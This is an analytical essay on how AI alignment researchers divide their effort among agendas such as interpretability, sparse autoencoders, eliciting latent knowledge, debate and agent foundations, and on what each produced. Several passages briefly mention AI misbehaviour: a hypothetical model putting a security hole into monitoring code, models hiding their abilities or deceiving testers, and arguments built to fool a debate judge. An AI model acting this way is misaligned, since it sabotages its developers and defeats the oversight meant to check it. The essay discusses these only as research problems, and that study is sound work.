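The best public estimates of how alignment researchers divide their effort come from the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, which covers the year to the end of November 2025. These are its figures for four agendas that study the inside of models:

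| Agenda | Equivalent full-time people | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, mostly with sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | 9 |

The theoretical agendas produced fewer papers on average. Shallow Review's *Theory* page lists ten papers on agent foundations, four on tiling agents and five on heuristic explanations, the category that includes ARC's work. The review's nine theoretical agendas have 65 papers in total, compared with 44 for sparse coding alone. The review lists six papers for debate.

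The largest agenda, which Shallow Review calls iterative alignment, has no champion. More than 500 people work on it, adjusting models by training them on judgements of their output. The review's *Methodology* page calls this work "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", and contrasts it with the tightly organised research on circuits at Anthropic. AI companies pay for it because they need models that do what customers ask. Commercial demand can therefore concentrate a field at least as well as an admired researcher can.

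The estimates are rough. The compilers say they are not specialists in most of these subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. Their entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" give the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60 people, so adding up the entries would probably count some people twice. Sparse coding has about 15 times as many papers as pragmatic interpretability but less than twice as many people, which probably reflects how the compilers sorted papers more than how hard people worked. A member of one listed group also complained that the titles given for its three papers seemed to be invented.

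Comparing years is even harder. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but its compilers think the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the increase that year probably came from a more thorough search, as the compilers partly acknowledge. In 2025 they also changed their categories to rely less on charismatic individuals and more on the type of solution. This may describe the field better, but it means nobody can use the review to measure whether champions' share of researchers rose or fell.

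Shallow Review also mostly covers work that is far enough along to write a paper about. It is likely to miss a champion's first years on an unfamiliar problem, so the small numbers for theory may be undercounts.

Funding is even harder to assign to agendas, because the review lists funders without totalling their grants. For sparse coding, it lists the funders as "everyone, roughly". Large grants also often go to whole organisations. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI general support, and Resolution's grant covers several lines of research, so neither sum measures what donors spent on agent foundations or debate.

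The counts show that researchers were spread very unevenly across the agendas, with far more working on reverse-engineering networks than on eliciting latent knowledge. They can't show whether people chose the crowded agendas because they trusted a champion, because the work looked promising or because they could get paid for it.

### The rush into sparse autoencoders

Personal accounts can help explain researchers' motives. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) describes joining "the nascent SAE [sparse autoencoder] bandwagon". He had heard about a way to trace how the features sparse autoencoders find work together to produce a model's output, and became "incredibly convinced" that methods like it would let researchers understand language models from end to end.

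He built a tool for viewing these circuits at a hackathon. He then joined a training programme under Neel Nanda, where he and a colleague tried to extend the method to another component of the network. They saw some promising signs, but afterwards he thought that existing sparse autoencoders might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. He also looked for the circuit that makes a small Google model refuse requests, and found little of interest. After six months he decided to leave mechanistic interpretability and arranged to work with Owain Evans, who studies how language models think, mainly by testing their behaviour.

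Tan took up a popular line of research, but his account gives little sign that he deferred to any one person. A result excited him before a well-known mentor gave him a way to work on it. He also left while others were still joining. He wrote in December 2024, before Nanda's team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, and said he felt conflicted about being pessimistic while others were growing more optimistic. This is one person's experience, and Tan partly blames his own motivation and research taste, and a lack of good mentorship.

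Nanda co-authored 12 of the papers listed on Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* page, more than a quarter, while Olah co-authored one. If a single person was steering researchers into this method in 2025, it was more likely Nanda, who supervised many newcomers, than Olah, the agenda's best-known champion. But a group that depends heavily on one mentor can still produce much of the evidence against its own method. Several of Nanda's papers are critical. One argues that sparse autoencoders do not find a model's basic units, and another is the study that found little benefit from adding them to ordinary classifiers.

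Many people also kept working on sparse coding after Nanda's team moved on. The review still estimated 50–100 people in the field at the end of 2025, even though it cites a critique whose title says the "bubble has popped". If newcomers had mainly been deferring to Nanda, we might have expected a quicker fall. Publication delays could explain some of the papers, and some people could have stayed because Anthropic was still interested. The method may also have given researchers a steady supply of projects they could finish. They could vary the training penalty, try another model or measure another property of the features, and publish the result.

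### Drift towards easy problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment theorist, thinks this attraction explains most of the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (2024), he argues that researchers drift towards problems they can make progress on, whether or not those problems are obstacles to safe AI. He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

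His explanation depends on who stays in the field. He imagines two newcomers who each spend a few months on a project. One chooses ELK, learns why it is difficult, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves to work on AI governance. The other chooses debate, gets some small results and carries on. Funders can see the small results but cannot easily tell whether they matter. After many such choices, most of the people left in the field work on easy problems, even if nobody decided that the easy problems were the important ones.

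If researchers tend to choose problems where progress is easiest, which is called streetlighting, then champions widen the search. A newcomer who spends six months on ELK without results will probably lose their funding, while someone with Christiano's reputation can work on it for years. Streetlighting would also produce crowds without hero worship, which fits the agenda that has more than 500 people and no leader.

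The history of debate only partly fits Wentworth's example. Researchers got more papers from the reading experiments than from the problem of obfuscated arguments, but Irving and his collaborators kept working on obfuscated arguments too. So the drift Wentworth describes can happen within an agenda as well as between agendas, and whether a project counts as streetlighting may depend more on the question its researchers choose than on their agenda.

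A larger weakness in Wentworth's argument is that we can't know most researchers are working on the wrong problems unless we know which problems are the right ones, and the field disagrees about that. Working on easy problems with clear results can be a distraction, but it can also help a young field learn which of its ideas are wrong. We can't settle this by counting papers, because paper counts favour finished work for the same reasons he says funders do.

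One reply, from a theorist whom MIRI used to pay, agreed that the field needed more people on the hard problems but partly blamed MIRI for the shortage. The theorist still thinks that any serious approach to alignment needs the broad aims of agent foundations, and credited MIRI with pioneering the subject and making important progress. But the theorist also thought MIRI had missed a chance to do much more, saying it talked too much to itself, kept its founders' biases and was too proud to engage properly with earlier research. When another reader asked what MIRI had neglected, the theorist named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory.

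The later history of debate gives this some support, because complexity theory was the source of both researchers' original hopes for debate and their best repairs to it. That doesn't show the same tools would have solved MIRI's problems. MIRI also didn't ignore neighbouring fields completely, since logical induction drew on research into how programs can learn from a stream of data.

The theorist also thought MIRI had narrowed the search by leaving it. When MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Its extreme pessimism also discouraged others from starting, because anyone who believed it had little reason to try. Champions may spread their loss of belief as well as their belief. Nobody can count the people who would have joined if MIRI had been more hopeful, but the theoretical work continued. Besides the ten papers on agent foundations,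 Shallow Review lists six for the learning-theoretic agenda, a related attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents, and ten on natural abstractions, which is about how minds form concepts.

In the reply, the theorist described having mostly avoided making these criticisms while on MIRI's payroll. MIRI never asked for silence, but the theorist still found it unnerving to criticise an employer. In a small field, a champion who employs most of the people qualified to judge an agenda will hear less criticism than the agenda deserves, and outsiders can take those employees' silence for agreement.

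Wentworth and the theorist both wanted to build a separate community for the harder problems. The theorist imagined it having its own organisations, conferences, forums and ways of recruiting people, mostly at doctoral level or above, and running experiments to test what the mathematicians propose. It would talk to the rest of the field without merging into it. That would protect unpopular work from the pull of easier projects. But MIRI was also a separate community with high standards for entry, and the theorist complains that it became an echo chamber.

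### Too few bets at the companies

The founders of Resolution make a similar complaint about AI companies. They say most safety research there has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They chose not to join a company partly because they thought even someone hired to try a different approach would find it hard to resist the more urgent work on current models. In their view, deadlines narrowed the search and an independent champion can widen it again.

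They had an interest in saying so, since they were explaining why the field needed another large organisation, and they gave no count. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, working on subjects from interpretability to model welfare, which does not look like a collapse.

But teams with different subjects may still depend on the same assumptions. The review says iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that a model would find it hard to deceive people without practice and that it learns roughly human concepts. A company could have several teams testing, training and monitoring its models, and all of them could fail if a model became good at deceiving its testers. Resolution's complaint is plausible if a "bet" means a set of assumptions, but much weaker if it means a team or a topic.

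Resolution could also narrow the search, as its founders recognise. They plan to give a handful of research directors substantial freedom to choose directions, hire staff and keep their own team cultures, although all will report to Irving. The founders expect to compete with other new groups for a small number of experienced researchers. They do not currently plan to take on people who need a lot of mentoring, and they worry that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers just when new ideas are especially valuable. Irving has a long record of backing an unpopular approach, but as head of a large organisation he will have unusual power over which other approaches get staff.

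### An attempt to produce new agendas

Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried to create new agendas. Its *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that the field needed far more approaches, but that the available mentors mostly guided people into a few existing ones. In response, Conjecture started Refine, an incubator that gave a few people some basic teaching and then a lot of feedback on their own ideas. The first group ran from August to October 2022.

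Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, wanted it to produce more researchers like Wentworth and Christiano, each with a radically different agenda. He wrote in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that none of the five participants met that standard. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

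He thought he could have recruited and trained participants better. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, the communities that already supplied most alignment researchers, so it was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant was also weak in at least one of the traits he thought they needed, such as generating their own ideas or coping with the stress of independent research. He also thought he had spent too little time on exercises that would have quickly given them a detailed understanding of the problem.

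Still, all the participants said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they published about 25 posts on a forum for alignment researchers. Someone who had discussed Refine with Shimi thought his verdict was too harsh, because even a perfectly run programme would rarely discover a new direction and would more often produce variations on existing ones. This person also thought Refine had been far too short.

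We can't learn much about Refine's method from five participants. Even if each had a 10% chance of founding a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate for a programme of this kind, the chance that none of them did so would be 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. Refine's result is therefore compatible with both a good method and a useless one.

Shimi came to doubt the goal of training people to invent agendas, because he thought it left the hardest question, what someone needs to do to solve alignment, to the next generation. He preferred to work on that question himself and did not plan another cohort. He also pointed to other programmes that were successfully training newcomers. The best known, SERI MATS, paired each participant with an established mentor, which is an efficient way to teach research but tends to send people into existing agendas. AFFINE, an intensive seminar in which participants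 teach one another, is closer to Refine because it concentrates on the deep difficulties of alignment and on finding new ways to frame them.

Refine gives some support to the view that champions are hard to replace. Its organisers could offer time, money and feedback, but they couldn't make anyone spend years on an idea that most of their colleagues thought was wrong.

### What a stubborn minority is worth

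A simple model shows when such people help. Suppose twenty researchers can choose between two agendas. If n people work on agenda A, it succeeds with probability

0.30 × (1 − e^(−n/5))

and if n people work on agenda B, it succeeds with probability

b × (1 − e^(−n/5))

The numbers are only illustrative. A's chance of success can never exceed 30%, however many people join, and b is the equivalent limit for B. Each extra person adds less than the one before. The first person on A adds 5.4 percentage points, but the twentieth adds only 0.12.

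If all twenty work on A, the chance of success is 29.5%. Now let b be 0.10, so that B is only a third as promising, and move two people to it. The chance that A succeeds falls to 29.2%, and B has a 3.3% chance. If the two agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.292) × (1 − 0.033) ≈ 31.5%

Putting two of the twenty people on B, the worse agenda, raises the field's chance of success by about two percentage points, because the other eighteen are almost as likely to succeed as all twenty would be. The best split puts six or seven people on B, for a chance of about 33%.

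The field gains from having two people on B even if they think it has a 50% chance and its ceiling is really 10%. It loses only if b is below about 0.012. Even if B is hopeless, the field loses less than 0.3 points by moving two people to it. A funder who thinks b is either 0.10 or zero should therefore back the minority if the chance that it is 0.10 is more than about 12%.

In principle, they don't need to be stubborn either. Anyone who asked where they could most improve the field's chances, rather than which agenda was best, would see that they could add more by working on B. Christiano's reasons for working at ARC are of this kind. In practice, stubbornness helps because jobs, mentors and the respect of colleagues are easier to find in A.

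The result depends on A being crowded. Suppose each agenda needs far more people before returns diminish, so that the 5 in both formulas becomes 50. Then twenty people on A have a 9.9% chance of success, and moving two to B lowers the overall chance to 9.4%. Resolution's founders think they are in this situation, and argue that theory needs one large organisation with many engineers. If they are right, two determined people with a neglected idea may achieve very little until they get a team.

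The gain also shrinks if the agendas tend to fail together. Here are the results for eighteen people on A and two on B, to compare with 29.5% when everyone works on A:

| How B relates to A, with b = 0.10 | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| They succeed or fail independently | 31.5% |
| Both need a shared condition that has a 50% chance of holding, and are otherwise independent | 30.6% |
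| B can succeed only if A does | 29.2% |

If A and B both depend on the same condition, such as researchers having enough time, the gain falls by roughly half. In the last case, B adds nothing, and the field would have done better to keep everyone on A.

All four championed agendas need results before AI becomes too capable to correct, and developers who will use those results. Backing all four gives no protection if either condition fails. The spread is still worthwhile because the agendas differ in what else they need. Debate could work even if nobody ever explains a large network. If human judges are too easily fooled for debate, ARC's explanations could still work. MIRI's search for a different way to build AI did not depend on modern networks being understandable, so it could have succeeded even if interpretability failed.

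By the same reasoning, Shimi was right to hold out for radically different agendas, even though they are hard to produce. A new variety of sparse autoencoder would probably fail for the same reasons as the old ones. The many researchers who took up that method in 2024 and 2025 produced dozens of papers, but many of these were closer to repeated attempts at one idea than to attempts at different ideas.

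## What did the field gain that it would otherwise have missed?

None of the four agendas has reached its main goal, but each has produced something that other people use. How much credit the champions deserve depends on whether that contribution came from the idea they were defending, and whether someone else would soon have produced it anyway. Nobody can be sure about the second, but it helps to look at who else was working on something similar and what happened when a champion left.

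### METR

ARC's most influential contribution is probably its model-testing team, whose work has little to do with eliciting latent knowledge. Beth Barnes started the team in 2022, the year after Christiano founded ARC, to test whether the newest AI models had dangerous abilities. OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of GPT-4 as part of its own testing, but did not let the team train the model further. In December 2023 the team became an independent nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

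METR's *Featured Research* lists 15 evaluations of models, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developers. METR did the other three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with METR, so they presumably benefit from the tests, even if part of the benefit is good publicity. METR has said it never meant to claim it was auditing anyone, so the partnerships don't amount to oversight.

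None of this depended on solving ELK. A team doesn't need to know what a model believes to measure whether it can finish a task, at least until models start hiding what they can do. Other people were close to the same idea. OpenAI was already asking outside experts to attack GPT-4, and by the end of 2023 the British and American governments had both announced testing institutes. Without ARC, the field would probably still have had independent testing within a year or so, but the people running it would have had less practice.

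Christiano helped METR by giving Barnes a place to start it at ARC, and perhaps through a reputation that made companies willing to share an unreleased model. ARC's theory of honest reporting contributed very little to METR.

### ELK as a shared problem

The field did gain a research problem from ARC's central bet, the one Christiano and colleagues had described. EleutherAI built a project on it, starting from Collin Burns's contrast-consistent search. Other researchers trained models to give wrong answers and then looked for the right answers inside the models. More than four years after the original report, Friedl and colleagues turned ARC's worry about human simulators into a theorem.

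Some of these people would have looked for hidden knowledge without ARC. EleutherAI also had more ordinary reasons to be interested. A language model learns to continue text that people wrote, and people often write false things, so the most likely continuation is not always true. There was also evidence that training on human feedback could make models less truthful unless developers worked to prevent it. Anyone worried about either problem might try reading the answer from a model's activations.

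Without ARC's work, the field might have taken longer to see why a model's success on questions people can check is such weak evidence about its answers to questions they can't. A human simulator, which gives the answers a person would give, gets all the checkable questions right. ARC explained this clearly before researchers had run many experiments that the problem could undermine, and that early explanation is what the field would most likely have missed for a few years.

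ELK is less useful as a benchmark. Researchers can score a method only when they already know the answers, so they can measure progress only on an easier version of the problem and have to rely on arguments for the rest.

### The tools and people of interpretability

Anthropic found the direction that restored its safety test of Sonnet 4.5 through a simple comparison of prompts, which didn't require reverse-engineering the model. Researchers had been adding and subtracting directions in word representations since 2013, and linear probes also predate the agenda, so developers would almost certainly have had both tools without Chris Olah.

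Sparse autoencoders owe more to his agenda, though the mathematics of recovering many rare signals from a few measurements also already existed. Nanda, in a talk on his team's change of direction, was less critical of them than the comparison with linear probes might suggest. He said they did badly when researchers knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but were "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody had expected. That is a real use, though a much more limited one than making every activation readable.

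The agenda may have contributed more by training people. Nanda thinks interpretability researchers now have two advantages over other safety researchers. They are used to working with a model's activations, even when the task isn't to explain the model, and they know many of the ways an investigation of a model can go wrong. He imagines a company catching a model putting a serious security hole into important monitoring code. The model might have been trying to sabotage the company or might just have been confused. The company is unlikely to respond properly unless someone can make a rigorous case for what happened and why it matters.

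People who have spent years making mistakes about how small circuits work should be fairly good at this. Nanda has an interest in saying so because he runs a team of them, but the claim is plausible and doesn't depend on anyone ever explaining a whole network. Without a champion there would have been fewer such people, though still some, because academic groups such as David Bau's were also looking inside language models.

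### Debate's critics

AI developers now use models to criticise other models' work, as in the proof-checking system built by Shao and colleagues. This resembles debate, but without the two opponents and the weaker judge. The laboratories would probably have trained critics without Irving, because a critic is a natural thing to try once a company wants to reward answers that take people too long to check. Complexity theorists had also studied weak judges listening to opposed provers long before 2018.

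It is harder to see who else would have found obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side of a debate can find. Barnes and Christiano found them by looking hard for ways to cheat in debate. A company whose critic model already improves its test scores has little reason to look for them.

The later history supports this. The first theoretical repair took three years to appear, and Irving co-authored it. If many other theorists had been eager to work on the problem, one of them would probably have found a repair sooner.

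### Logical induction

Logical induction is the opposite case to METR. It came entirely from MIRI's central bet, and nobody else seems to have been close to finding it. Even the two half-solutions that led to it were MIRI's own papers.

It is harder to show that other researchers took up the work. Most of the people who have built on it, such as Abram Demski, were already interested in MIRI's questions. The MIRI employee who called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" also said that many of its ideas had become foundational to broader discussions of agency in AI, but gave no examples. The employee was answering someone who asked how MIRI could tell that its projects had met their goals and that the goals were worth meeting.

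MIRI's work may have influenced ARC's heuristic arguments, which address the similar question of what to believe about a mathematical claim before anyone has proved it. Christiano had also been the most favourable of MIRI's reviewers in 2016. But number theorists were already reasoning about primes in this way, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

MIRI's influence is easier to see outside the mathematics, especially in its early descriptions of the alignment problem. But MIRI had been writing about the dangers of AI for years before it took up agent foundations, so the field would probably have had those descriptions even without that research.

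### When star scientists die

Economists have measured what happens to a line of research when it loses its leading figure. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still doing research. The title comes from Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die.

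For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, the researchers collected the most closely related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They matched articles by subject, regardless of who had cited or worked with whom. They treated each collection as one subfield and compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who had not died. They chose the comparison group by finding papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, by scientists of about the same age. Activity in both groups followed similar trends before the deaths, so a gap that opened afterwards is a reasonable estimate of the deaths' effect.

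They left out the dead scientists' own papers and counted everyone else's:

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, in the top 1% by citations | +38% |
| By everyone else, in the bottom quarter by citations | −3%, not clearly different from zero |
| By all authors | +5.2%, not clearly different from zero |

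Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so a small rise among everyone else was enough to make up for a large fall among them:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

This is close to the measured total. The subfields did not shrink, but different people were writing the papers.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but brought newer ideas from elsewhere. The only papers that became more common were those that cited none of the subfield's earlier articles.

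Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to take on a famous rival. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a scientist with more citations than the median, compared with about 4% for the rest. The scientists had not been keeping outsiders out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. After a death, outsiders do seem to have found it harder to enter where many of the scientist's collaborators controlled funding, although that evidence is weaker.

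If AI alignment worked like this, a champion as prominent as Olah would be keeping away people with fresh methods, and reverse-engineering would improve when he moved on. The finding also fits the complaint that MIRI's researchers talked too much among themselves and neglected useful ideas from other fields.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over, though. American medical schools alone employ more than 200,000 people, so a subfield that loses its star has plenty of outsiders nearby. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* found only five papers in a year on the kind of explanation ARC works on. In an agenda that small, collaborators may write most of the papers. Suppose they write 80% of them and the percentage changes are the same as in the life sciences. Then the total changes by

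0.80 × (−20.7%) + 0.20 × 8.6% ≈ −15%

Even this assumes that outsiders would take up agent foundations. People stayed away from it mainly because they doubted it was useful, and they would still doubt it after its champion left.

The deaths also came late in successful careers, usually in subfields that already had dozens of papers, so they don't show whether those subfields would have existed without the scientists who built them. Azoulay and colleagues think the stars' net contribution over a whole career was probably positive. They add that the prospect of shaping a field may encourage researchers to take risks, and that a gatekeeper may do good when a field is starting, because people can then build on shared assumptions. Most of the alignment agendas are still at about that stage.

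Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to industrial research, or to sciences that need expensive equipment, where insiders are likely to inherit control. Interpretability at the AI companies is industrial research that needs expensive equipment, and outsiders can't study the inside of a leading model unless its developer lets them. Agent foundations is closer to the opposite case, because people work on it alone or in small groups, and Azoulay and colleagues expect new ideas to enter such fields more easily.

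The work at ARC sped up during Christiano's two years away, the closest parallel in alignment to one of these deaths. The work of MIRI's agent foundations team also continued, at least for a while, after Yudkowsky and Soares stopped supporting it. The deaths are better evidence because the scientists did not choose them, whereas champions choose when to leave and may go because somebody good can take over or because the agenda is already fading. Four agendas would also be too few to learn much from.

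### Was agent foundations worth its cost?

MIRI's agenda is the hardest to judge, because it took years and its main result has the fewest obvious users. Its defenders can say that it was cheap. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. If that was typical, the four years in which agent foundations was its main work cost about $6.6 million, roughly 4% of the grant that Resolution has just received. Dewey, a sceptic, gave the agenda a 10% chance of helping significantly, and most donors who worry about an AI catastrophe should be happy to pay $6.6 million for that chance.

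The agenda also looked more sensible in 2013 than it does now, because it was much less clear then that neural networks would become the dominant approach to AI. Yudkowsky had not expected much from them, and has since admitted that this was a mistake. If nobody knows what kind of AI is coming, it makes sense to pay a few people to study problems that any agent might face, especially when very few others are going to do it.

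Critics can answer that the researchers' time mattered more than the money. Few people were working on alignment in those years, and MIRI employed several who were unusually good at mathematics. If they had studied neural networks instead, they might have shaped a field that hundreds of people later entered. Open Philanthropy's advisers had given MIRI a reason to switch in 2016. And if MIRI is right today that the best hope is for governments to halt frontier research, it could have used the decade it spent on theorems to persuade them.

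That last criticism is the most painful, but it relies heavily on hindsight, since few officials would have listened to a proposal to halt AI research in 2014. The point about neural networks is stronger, though researchers are harder to redirect than money. Demski, for example, went back to the same problems in 2024 without a salary. A funder who had refused to pay for agent foundations in 2013 might have got a few unenthusiastic interpretability researchers, or lost those people to some other branch of mathematics.

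On balance, the agenda was worth funding when it began. It was cheap, nobody else was doing it, and it produced one result that experts admired. The case for funding what came next is much weaker. In 2020 alone, MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million, more than the estimated cost of those first four years combined. Most of its effort had by then gone into the closed research push, which gave the field almost nothing.

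### Failures worth publishing

A good account of a failure can save a lot of work. Suppose ten newcomers would each spend six months on a method that doesn't work, as Tan spent six months on circuits in language models. If half of them do something else because of a report, that saves 30 months of research. People who already know the method doesn't work might need two or three months to write the report.

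How much wasted work a report of a failure helps other researchers avoid depends on how much it explains. Readers need to know what failed and under what conditions to tell whether their own version would fail too. A vague report may discourage people who had found a way around the problem.

Barnes and Christiano's account of obfuscated arguments is the best published report of a failure. It explains how to build such an argument, so anyone who invents a new form of debate can check whether these arguments defeat it. Irving and his later collaborators designed their protocols with this problem in mind. Only a small group played the original debates, but the theoretical difficulty doesn't depend on those players.

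ARC's list of failed proposals for ELK is nearly as useful and took much less work to produce. A newcomer can read the counterexample to each main type of proposal in an afternoon. But the counterexamples describe networks that might exist and that no one has trained. Someone with evidence that real networks differ would have to reopen the question, and might not bother after seeing so many ideas marked as broken.

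The experiments with sparse autoencoders used real models, and Kantamneni and colleagues tested so many tasks that bad luck is unlikely to explain their result. Many people still kept working on sparse coding. Some may have ignored the warning, and others may have wanted autoencoders for open-ended searches, which the tests mostly left out. Publishing the result may therefore have changed what people did with the method more than how many people used it.

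The field also gained something from EleutherAI's disappointing results on detecting anomalies. Researchers often don't publish work like this, because a method that does no better than a simple one makes a dull paper. EleutherAI did publish, so anyone who wants to try a mechanistic detector can see which simple methods it has to beat.

MIRI's closed research push is the exception, because outsiders still don't know in any detail what it tried. The same employee, asked what MIRI had learned from its past projects, said that projects need an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, and that smaller and clearer ones succeed more often. These lessons apply to most projects in any field, and the employee apologised that the answer felt "sort of useless".

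So the admission may have put people off similar approaches, as a published failure would, but nobody could use it to work out which of those approaches deserved to be abandoned. MIRI's reason for secrecy is weaker for an approach that didn't work, although one that nearly worked could still be dangerous in the wrong hands. Nearly six years after the admission, MIRI could at least ask a few trusted outsiders to read the old work and say publicly whether the team, the problem or the theory was to blame.
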